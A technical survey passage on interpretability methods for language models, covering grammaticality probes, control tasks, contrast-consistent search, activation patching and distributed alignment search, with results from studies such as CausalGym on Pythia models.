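Here $h$ is the activation, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If $w\cdot h+b$ comes to 1.4, the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.80. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it.

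The choice of sentences matters as much for a probe as for a minimal-pair test. In ordinary text, where attractors are rare, a probe could score well by reading the number of the last noun before the verb. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which follows the small model Pythia-410M through its training, therefore starts from the 71,704 sentences in the agreement corpus of Linzen and colleagues that have one to four attractors. But an attractor always differs in number from the subject, so a probe trained only on these sentences could read the attractor's number and give the opposite answer. Balancing the data so that nouns between the subject and the verb match the subject in number as often as they differ from it would block both shortcuts.

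### Decoding grammaticality layer by layer

Each BLiMP sentence is either grammatical or ungrammatical, which provides the labels needed to train a probe. *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL and recorded the activation at the last token in each of its 48 layers. For every layer and every BLiMP set, it trained a linear probe to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and tested the probe on other sentences from the same set. This gives a score for each layer, whereas sentence probabilities reflect only the model's final output.

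The scores rose through roughly the first third of the layers and then declined slightly. To compare phenomena, He and colleagues noted the first layer at which a score reached 99% of its peak. Reaching that level took about 14 layers for purely syntactic contrasts such as islands, 16 for word forms, including agreement, and 20 for contrasts that also involve meaning, such as negative polarity items. Sets with more complex sentences tended to take more layers, with a correlation of 0.58.

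These figures leave out 26 of the 67 sets because a much simpler method could solve them. He and colleagues also trained classifiers on GloVe vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context. The classifiers used the average of the vectors for all the words in a sentence, which discards word order, and still scored above 0.9 out of 1 on those 26 sets. In a pair like "No boy knew fewer than six guys" and "\*No boy knew at most six guys", a classifier can succeed by detecting "at most". Leaving out the easiest sets reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a set on which the GloVe classifier scored 0.85 would still be included.

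A probe is more convincing if it works on sentences unlike those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained linear probes on the internal states of six open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies. The probes did better than sentence probability on BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym, although few errors in those collections look like random damage. They did worse than probability at distinguishing plausible from implausible sentences, as one would expect if they detect grammaticality rather than likelihood.

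Probes improve on probability most clearly when sentences are not paired, because probability separates unpaired sentences poorly. On Dutch sentences, a probe trained on English activations from Gemma 2 9B reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for probability. When the same sentences were arranged in minimal pairs, probability did slightly better than the probe, at 86% against 84%. The comparison may favour the probes a little, because Wang and colleagues divided each log-probability by the number of tokens, which lowered accuracy in tests by Ide and colleagues.

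Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the activations of grammatical sentences, averaged those of ungrammatical ones, and took the difference:

$$\theta=\mu_{\text{grammatical}}-\mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

The probe centres the activations, then calls a sentence grammatical if $\theta\cdot h$ is positive. Li and Kim built it from LI-Adger, the collection of linguists' examples, and tested it on BLiMP. They counted a BLiMP set as a success if the probe beat an identical probe built with shuffled labels, both significantly and by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the sets for a 14-million-parameter Pythia model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. A probe can meet this standard without being highly accurate. In a related test on five of the strongest models,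 the successful probes averaged 66.6% accuracy on English, where guessing would give 50%.

Two further checks make it more likely that the probes detect grammaticality. The sentences "These dogs like to jump" and "\*These dogs likes to jump" are identical until the verb, where the second becomes ungrammatical. Probes found no signal at the token before the error but found one at the error itself. Li and Kim also built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability would have learned the labels backwards, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

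Li and Kim leave open whether the models use this direction to predict words. On some BLiMP sets the probe outperformed the probabilities in nearly every model, but on others it did worse. Li and Kim suggest that grammatical information in the activations doesn't always reach the output.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it may learn the answers from the labels instead of finding them in the activations. The activation at "author" usually identifies the word, so a powerful probe could memorise that "author" is singular and "authors" is plural, even if the language model had never grouped nouns by number. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

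They proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. The real task in one of their experiments was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept it for every occurrence of that word. "Cat" might be a verb throughout, and "ran" a determiner. Nothing about language connects the words to these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

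$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

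All three probes identify parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on the meaningless task, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

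A control task for agreement needs labels that depend on a word but not on the subject. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* assigns them by the last token before the verb, so "senators" in that position would always get the same label, whatever the subject was. Li and Kim use shuffled labels instead. If a researcher shuffles labels sentence by sentence, even a probe that memorises every training example will be near chance on new ones. Shuffling shows whether a result is better than chance, but a control task is needed to show how much of it could come from memorising words. Arora and colleagues adapted control tasks to interventions.

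*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but the measure has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb. A probe does best on the control task purely by memorising each word's label, so that task may be a poor match for the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which also takes into account how hard they are for the probe to extract.

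Even a selective probe can detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest. Amini and colleagues found that probes could predict a Spanish noun's grammatical gender from the activations for whole sentences with over 90% accuracy. They then added a counterpart of each sentence, changing the gender of the noun and of every word that agrees with it. For example, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" became "La programadora talentosa escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code"). Accuracy fell to around 60%, close to chance. In the original sentences, other content had often indicated the gender. A sentence about giving birth, for instance, is likely to have a feminine subject.

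### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If probes measured the knowledge a model uses to make grammatical choices, models with higher probe scores should do better on minimal pairs. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3, RoBERTa and T5.

Their probes read sentence structure in the form of a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The author near the senators smiles", "author" depends on "smiles", and "senators" depends on "author". "Senators" is next to the verb in the sentence but two links away from it in the tree. The best-known of their probes, the structural probe, learns a matrix $B$ that makes distances between activations match distances in the tree:

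$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\approx d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$. Joining the words with the smallest predicted distances produces a tree, and the score is the share of correct links it contains. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a variant of this probe with an orthogonal transformation and a third probe that predicts which word each word depends on.

They trained the probes on parsed newspaper text, chose the best layer for each model, and applied the probes to BLiMP's grammatical sentences. They then tried to predict the BLiMP accuracy of the 32 models from their probe scores:

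| Probe | BLiMP points per additional probe point | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation in BLiMP accuracy the probe scores explain, with a correction that can make it negative. No probe's scores explained more than 5% of the variation, and none of the relationships was statistically significant. On subject-verb agreement alone, models with higher structural-probe scores did slightly worse, but this relationship was not significant either.

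The one exception was anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", where two of the three probes had a significant relationship with accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues give this result little weight because a control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms. They had trained that probe to recover distances between GloVe vectors, which contain no information about the structure of a particular sentence, so one such correlation isn't good evidence that syntax is responsible.

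Agreement requires only the link between subject and verb, not a complete syntax tree. For four difficult BLiMP sets on agreement and filler-gap dependencies, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe had recovered the relevant link. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on the same pair only 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two unrelated coin flips.

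This is good evidence against inferring a model's grammatical accuracy from how well a probe recovers parse trees from its activations. It doesn't show that the models ignore sentence structure, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't change any activations. A model may also encode structure in a form that these probes miss. Comparing models with each other also doesn't test whether each one uses its tree. If they all used their trees equally well, differences in BLiMP accuracy might come entirely from something else, such as vocabulary.

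Thirty-two models are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. Many of the models belong to the same families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The result concerns probes for parse trees and may not apply to the grammaticality probes of Wang and colleagues or of Li and Kim.

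### Contrast pairs without labels

All of these probes need labels, which linguists can supply for grammar but nobody can supply for questions that people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses paired inputs instead of labels to try to find a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. CCS is now mainly of historical interest, but the objections to it apply to any attempt to find a property in activations without labels.

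CCS starts from contrast pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Like a minimal pair, the two texts are nearly identical, but they differ in truth rather than grammaticality. The researcher records the activations for both versions of every question. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions, and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, removes most of the difference due to the answer word itself. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", and training minimises the sum of two losses:

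$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2\qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The consistency loss is low when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. With $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. With both probabilities at 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25.

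Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten collections of questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A prompt full of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still scored 83.8% on those prompts. However, correct answers in the prompt had a similar effect on the model, so its accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual rather than because it was misleading. The losses also don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

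Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that truth isn't the only feature that minimizes the consistency and confidence losses. For any yes-or-no feature $h$ of a question, with a value of 1 or 0, a probe that outputs $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ has a consistency loss of $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2=0$. One of its two outputs is always zero, so the confidence loss is also zero.

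The same problem would arise in a search for grammaticality. Suppose a researcher applied CCS to pairs like "The author near the senators is" and "The author near the senators are". A probe that detected whether the verb matched its subject would have zero loss, but so would one that detected whether the verb matched the nearest noun, because both probes would give opposite answers to the two versions.

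The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts asking whether a movie review was positive. With the language model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation and has no consistency loss, behaved much the same way. In the original experiments, a version of PCA had also scored 70.1%, only about one point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

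Later work has tried to repair CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately to reduce the influence of distracting features, and *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts the search as an eigenvalue problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) moves away from activations and instead searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. This method scored 77.0% on a set of mathematics problems and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. CCS scored 67.0% and 63.0%, even with the best layer.

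The newer methods haven't solved the problem of prominent features. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models. On political statements, most methods were good at identifying a statement's political leaning but poor at identifying whether it was true, even when the prompt asked about truth. None was reliable when the data had a prominent distracting feature, when nearly all training examples had the same answer, or when some questions had no definite answer. Combining methods helped only partly.

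Directions found by CCS can also stop working when the context changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs produced probes with at least 90% accuracy on generic factual questions asked without a preceding conversation. After longer conversations, these probes often did worse than chance on the same kind of question. Wang and colleagues, like Li and Kim, tested their grammaticality probes on isolated sentences, so those probes may have the same weakness.

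## Swapping internal states between paired sentences

A probe can read the subject's number from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information to predict the verb. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether the predicted verb changes. They usually take the new activations from a second sentence, so these experiments also depend on well-matched pairs.

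### Two grammatical openings

Acceptability scoring usually pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, but such a pair can't be used to intervene on the subject's number. "The author near the senators is good" and the version with "are" have the same words before the verb, so a left-to-right model computes the same activations for those words, and swapping those activations would have no effect.

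Arora and colleagues instead pair two grammatical openings that call for different next words:

| | Opening | Expected next word |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The author near the senators | is |
| Source | The authors near the senators | are |

The model runs on the base, and the source supplies the replacement activations. "Senators" is plural in both openings, so if a swap changes the prediction from "is" to "are", a different attractor can't be the cause. BLiMP doesn't provide pairs in which both sentences are grammatical, because one sentence in each of its pairs is ungrammatical by design. Arora and colleagues therefore started from SyntaxGym, whose items usually include two grammatical versions.

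### Activation patching

The simplest intervention is activation patching, which replaces a whole activation. For the pair above, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the source and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the base and record the probabilities of "is" and "are".
3. Run the model on the base again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with the stored one from the source. The later layers continue from the altered activation.
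4. Compare the new probabilities with the old ones.

The two runs on the base differ only in the replaced activation, so that replacement must have caused any change in the prediction.

The effect of a swap depends on where the researcher makes it. Swapping at "The" does nothing, because the base and source have identical activations there. Swapping at "author" before the first layer is equivalent to typing "authors" instead, so the model must predict exactly what it predicts for the source. Swapping at the last token after the last layer also gives the source's prediction, because the next-word probabilities depend only on that activation.

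Swaps in the middle layers are the most informative. If, in a middle layer, a swap at "senators" changes the verb and a swap at "author" no longer does, the model must have copied the subject's number from "author" to "senators" in an earlier layer.

If the tokeniser splits "authors" into two tokens but leaves "author" whole, the positions in the two openings no longer match. Arora and colleagues handle this by dividing each opening into parts, such as the subject and the preposition, and swapping activations only at the last token of a part.

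### Early interventions, 2018 to 2021

The first interventions on grammar adjusted a network's activations directly instead of copying them from a paired sentence. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict from an LSTM's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then paused the network just after the subject, shifted its activations slightly to bring the probes' predictions closer to the right answer, and ran it on the rest of the sentence. The network's accuracy on agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and on nonsense sentences from 70.7% to 75.6%, so the probes had found information that the network used for agreement.

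In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about a property from the activations that BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from the activations, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label.

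When Elazar and colleagues removed detailed part-of-speech information from BERT, its accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 57.0% to 6.0%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 24.7%, so a large part of the drop was specific to parts of speech. But removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9%, although a probe could identify this property with 85.5% accuracy. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers.

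Removing a property shows whether a model depends on it, but not whether the model uses it as the grammar requires. AlterRep, a method from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), tests this by changing the property to its opposite. If a sentence has the subject "the skater" and the relative clause "the officers love", its main verb must agree with "skater". AlterRep alters the information about whether the hidden verb is inside the relative clause, and the test is whether the verb's predicted number then shifts in the direction expected from English grammar.

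Researchers also began to take replacement values from a paired input. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied gender bias by comparing "The nurse said that" with "The man said that". GPT-2 continued the nurse sentence with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%, and the man sentence with "she" 2.4% and "he" 31.5%. The study then reran the nurse sentence with a single neuron set to its value from the man sentence. A related test swapped attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Swapping only ten of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as swapping all of them.

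Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied this method to subject-verb agreement in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). They changed nouns such as "author" to their plurals in 300 openings for each sentence structure, then swapped the value of one neuron at a time in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. The effects were close to zero in a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, so the effects in the trained model came almost entirely from its training rather than from the network's design.

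Amini and colleagues point out that researchers who edit activations directly can rarely be sure they have changed only one property. They add that pairs built from templates avoid this problem in the input, but cover a narrow range of sentences and may not reflect natural language.

### Swapping along one direction

Patching a whole activation transfers everything it contains. If the verb changes, the researcher knows that the subject's number was somewhere in the activation, but not how it was encoded. Swapping a single neuron is more precise, but a network can spread one piece of information over many neurons.

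A one-direction swap lies between the two. Write $b$ for the base activation, $s$ for the source activation and $a$ for a direction of length one. The new activation is:

$$b^{*}=b+(s\cdot a-b\cdot a)\,a$$

The product $b\cdot a$ measures how far the base activation lies along the direction $a$, and $s\cdot a$ does the same for the source. The formula changes the base activation's position along $a$ to match the source's and leaves everything at right angles to $a$ unchanged.

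Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let $b=(2,1)$, $s=(-1,3)$ and $a=(1,0)$. Then $b\cdot a=2$ and $s\cdot a=-1$, a difference of $-3$:

$$b^{*}=(2,1)-3\,(1,0)=(-1,1)$$

The first number now comes from the source, and the second still comes from the base. The result depends on the length of $a$. With $a=(2,0)$, the formula would give $(-10,1)$, whose first number is far past the source's.

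In this example, the swap replaces a single neuron because $a$ points along one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show why other directions are necessary. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2$$

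It outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2-1.8$ is above zero, which gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, transferring only the first input should give "true", because the first input becomes 1 and the second is already 1.

The neurons have the values (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Replacing the first neuron's base value with its source value gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network wrongly outputs "false". Neither neuron holds the first input by itself.

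Swapping along $a=(0.94,0.34)$ works. The base's value along this direction is 0 and the source's is 1, so the new activation is (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true". With (1, 0) as the source, the same swap still gives (0.60, 1.28), whereas patching both neurons would also bring over the second input and make the output "false". A researcher who tried only single neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't represent its inputs separately.

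### How distributed alignment search finds the direction

In the tiny network, one can calculate the right direction from the weights. In a language model, somebody has to find it. Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction from examples. In the version that Arora and colleagues use, training starts from a random direction and repeats the following steps:

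1. Take a base and a source, and swap their activations along the current direction.
2. Let the model finish its run on the base, and read the probability it gives to the source's expected next word.
3. Adjust the direction slightly to raise that probability.

The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. With $y_s$ as the source's next word and $p_a$ as the model's probability after a swap along $a$, training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss over the training pairs:

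$$\min_a\;-\sum_{(\text{base},\,\text{source})}\ln p_{a}(y_s\mid\text{base},\text{source})$$

The weights of a linear probe point from one class to the other, so a researcher can also use that direction in the same swap. A probe learns to tell singular activations from plural ones without access to the model's predictions, while DAS trains on those predictions to find the direction that changes them most.

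The original method is more general because it learns a rotation of the whole activation space and can assign several dimensions to each piece of information. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. Researchers originally had to choose the number of dimensions by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns this number.

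Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, with both matching or both differing. A natural solution is to check each pair and then compare the two answers. To test whether the network did this, they used swaps and counted how often its output agreed with what this solution would give. With DAS, agreement in the first layer reached 100%. The best groups of neurons from an exhaustive search reached 60%, compared with 50% by chance.

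In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found dimensions that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, and swaps along those dimensions worked perfectly. But they could also split the dimensions almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so BERT apparently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. A successful swap therefore shows that the model uses the swapped dimensions, but the researcher may still be wrong about what they encode.

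### Measuring the shift

Arora and colleagues measure the effect of a swap with the log odds-ratio. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities on the base before the swap and $p^{*}$ its probabilities afterwards. For the senators pair:

$$\text{log odds-ratio}=\ln\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}\times\frac{p^{*}(\text{are})}{p^{*}(\text{is})}\right)$$

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and 0.15 and 0.45 afterwards. "Is" was six times as probable as "are" before the swap, and "are" is three times as probable as "is" after it. The score is the logarithm of the product of these ratios, $\ln(6\times3)\approx2.9$. A score of zero means the swap didn't change the balance between the two words, and a negative score means it made the base's word more likely relative to the source's.

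A positive score doesn't mean that the prediction has flipped. If the probabilities after the swap were 0.3 for "is" and 0.2 for "are", the score would be $\ln 4\approx1.4$, but "is" would still be more probable. The measure also has no upper limit, so a score means little without something to compare it with.

### The CausalGym benchmark

Before 2024, researchers had mostly tested each new method on its own small set of examples. CausalGym made it possible to compare methods on the same grammatical tasks. It has 29 tasks, 28 adapted from SyntaxGym and one new, in five groups:

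| Group | Tasks | Base and next word | Source and next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The guard behind the managers → is | The guards behind the managers → are |
| Licensing | 7 | No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown → any | The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown → some |
| Garden-path effects | 6 | As the criminal slept the woman → was | As the criminal shot the woman → for |
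| Clause structure | 4 | While the lawyers lost the plans → they | The lawyers lost the plans → full stop |
| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know that the uncle grabbed → him | I know what the uncle grabbed → full stop |

The word that fits the source sentence is sometimes grammatical after the base sentence too. The new task pairs "John walked because", which makes "he" the likelier pronoun, with "Jane walked because", which makes "she" likelier. "John walked because she was late" is grammatical, so this task tests which pronoun the model gives a higher probability rather than whether it avoids an error.

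SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, too few to train DAS, so Arora and colleagues turned the items into templates and combined their parts to produce new pairs, removing options that would have sounded questionable. For each task they generated 200 training pairs and 50 test pairs. They used each pair twice, swapping base and source the second time, which gave 400 training examples and 100 test examples, with no overlap between the two sets.

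The study tested nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without any intervention, the smallest model gave the expected word a higher probability than the alternative 62% of the time, and the largest did so 89% of the time (chance is 50%).

In a Transformer, each token has a vector that every layer reads and adds to. For the subject's number to affect the verb, at least one token's vector must contain it at every layer. Arora and colleagues therefore tried every part of the opening at each layer, kept the highest average log odds-ratio, and averaged these values over the layers to get the score.

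Seven methods supplied the direction for the swap. The table gives their results for the one-billion-parameter model, averaged over all tasks, along with the results for patching the whole activation. The last column subtracts a control that measures how well a method can force arbitrary outputs.

| Method | How it chooses the direction | Log odds-ratio | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|---|
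| DAS | Raises the probability of the source's word | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | Separates the two classes of activation | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one class average from the other | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | Subtracts the centres of two clusters, without labels | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| PCA | Takes the direction of greatest variation, without labels | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Adjusts the difference in means for variation within each class | 0.29 | 0.36 |
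| Random | Picks any direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Whole activation | Uses no direction | 4.23 | 4.29 |

DAS had the highest raw score at every model size. Its swap changed the odds between the two words by a factor of about 46,000, compared with about 39 for the probes.

The methods without labels did well on some tasks and badly on others. For negative polarity items such as "ever" after a subject with "no", PCA scored 6.67 and the difference in means 7.09. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in the senators example, PCA scored only 0.36, while the difference in means scored 3.86. The subject noun changes from one agreement example to the next, so the direction of greatest variation, which PCA finds, probably reflects which noun it is rather than whether it is plural.

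### Making the model say "dog"

The DAS score looks too good. Patching the whole activation, which transfers everything the model has computed about the source at that point, scored 4.23. Swapping along one direction, as DAS does, should transfer less, but it scored more than twice as much on a logarithmic scale.

Earlier results had already given reasons for suspicion. Geiger and colleagues had applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed at chance. DAS couldn't produce the desired outputs in small networks, but it partly succeeded in networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the input. Wu and colleagues had also found substantial effects in an untrained network, and when they used irrelevant words as the target outputs.

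Arora and colleagues turned the second of these tests into a control task, adapting the idea from Hewitt and Liang's work on probes. They kept the same openings but replaced the expected words with "dog" and "give", so in the pronoun task "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". No rule of English connects the name "John" with the word "dog", so a method that can make the model follow this pattern is forcing the output rather than using something the model has learned. Selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus the log odds-ratio on the control task.

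DAS can succeed at the control task because one direction can do two jobs. Suppose that the first number in an activation encodes the subject's number, and that later layers use the second number to choose between "dog" and "give", with lower values favouring "give". Let the base be $(2,1)$ and the source $(-2,1)$. They differ only in the subject's number, so patching the whole activation has no effect on the choice between "dog" and "give". But a swap along $a=(0.6,0.8)$ gives:

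$$b^{*}=(2,1)-2.4\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.56,-0.92)$$

The second number was 1 in both the base and the source, but the swap has changed it to −0.92. This change comes from the difference in the first number, and it makes the model favour "give". DAS will learn such a direction if swapping along it produces the desired output. Probe training doesn't select for it, because the model's output isn't part of that training.

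Subtracting the control lowers DAS's score from 10.74 to 3.34, below the probes at 4.24. The drop is especially large for "ever" after a subject with "no" and a relative clause, where DAS falls from 14.09 to 2.02 and the probes stay at about 7.1. Most of DAS's apparent advantage therefore comes from its power to push the model towards a chosen word, so its raw score is poor evidence that the model has learned the distinction.

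A harder task shows the same problem without any control. It uses openings that begin "I know what the mother said", continue with three more verbs of saying or thinking, and end with "your friend sent". The next token should be a full stop. The one-billion-parameter model chose correctly only 54% of the time, so it barely distinguished these sentences from the versions with "that". The probes scored 0.57, as expected if there was little to transfer, but DAS scored 5.79.

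DAS may have found a direction that reflects the real distinction and added a component that affects the output, so the reversal doesn't mean that only probes find the right directions. Because the control task keeps the same two classes of opening, DAS still has to detect whether the subject is "John" or "Jane" before it can produce "dog" or "give". Subtracting the control score lowers DAS's score because of the added component, but doesn't show that the rest of the direction is spurious.

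The probes' lead also varies by task and model size. Probes were more selective on 19 of the 29 tasks and DAS on the other ten, including all four on clause structure. On average, DAS was more selective in the two smallest models, the two methods were equal at 70 million parameters, and probes were more selective in every larger model.

Another reason for caution is that the probes' selectivity (4.24) is higher than their raw score (3.66), which can happen only if their swaps sometimes had a negative effect on the control task. The biggest increase, from 5.59 to 11.38, was for openings like "What the young man did was", which calls for "make", paired with "What the young man ate was". The control word "give" could fill the same place as "make", so a swap that makes "make" less likely probably makes "give" less likely too. If so, the control words were not truly arbitrary for this task. Without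 the two tasks of this type, the probes average about 3.9 and DAS still averages 3.3, so the probes still score higher.

When a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, both methods give strong evidence that the one-billion-parameter model predicts the verb using a direction that distinguishes singular from plural subjects. DAS scored 5.81 on the raw measure and 4.74 after the control. The probes scored 4.78 and 6.26, although their training used no information about the model's output. A raw score of 4.78 means that changing the activation along one direction shifted the odds between "is" and "are" by a factor of about 120.

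Arora and colleagues tested only English, two-valued distinctions, and methods that swap a single direction. All the Pythia models learned from the same text in the same order, so models with other training data may work differently. Later studies, including *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), have followed CausalGym and other causal studies in intervening on the model instead of relying on probes. The 2026 paper notes that causal work on what different constructions share has mostly compared tokens and has seldom looked at smaller parts of the model, such as attention heads.

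### Access to the model's weights

All these methods require the model's weights. Acceptability scoring, by contrast, needs only token probabilities, which some commercial services have provided. In activation patching, a researcher reads and overwrites activations in the middle of a run, and DAS also requires calculating how a small change in the direction would alter the output. Neither is possible through a service that returns only text or token probabilities, so researchers outside the companies can't run these experiments on the strongest commercial models. The studies described here used GPT-2, BERT, Pythia and other models that anyone can download, or networks that the researchers trained themselves.

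## When an intervention gives a misleading answer

Suppose a researcher swaps activations along one direction between "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", and the model's prediction for the first phrase changes from "is" to "are". This shows that the model can arrive at "are" through a change along that direction. It doesn't show that the model does so when it reads an ordinary sentence, which is usually what the researcher wants to know.

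A swap can produce the expected word for the wrong reason, as CausalGym's control with "dog" and "give" showed. This can happen because the search that found the swap was too flexible, because the swap switches on a part of the network that is normally inactive, or because it creates an activation that the model never produces on its own. One swap can have several of these problems at once.

### Maps that fit any network

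The rotation that DAS learns is a linear function, but the logic of the method doesn't require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the rotation is replaced by any invertible function, called an alignment map. The researcher applies the map to the base and source activations, copies some of the resulting numbers from the source to the base, and applies the inverse map to turn the result back into an activation.

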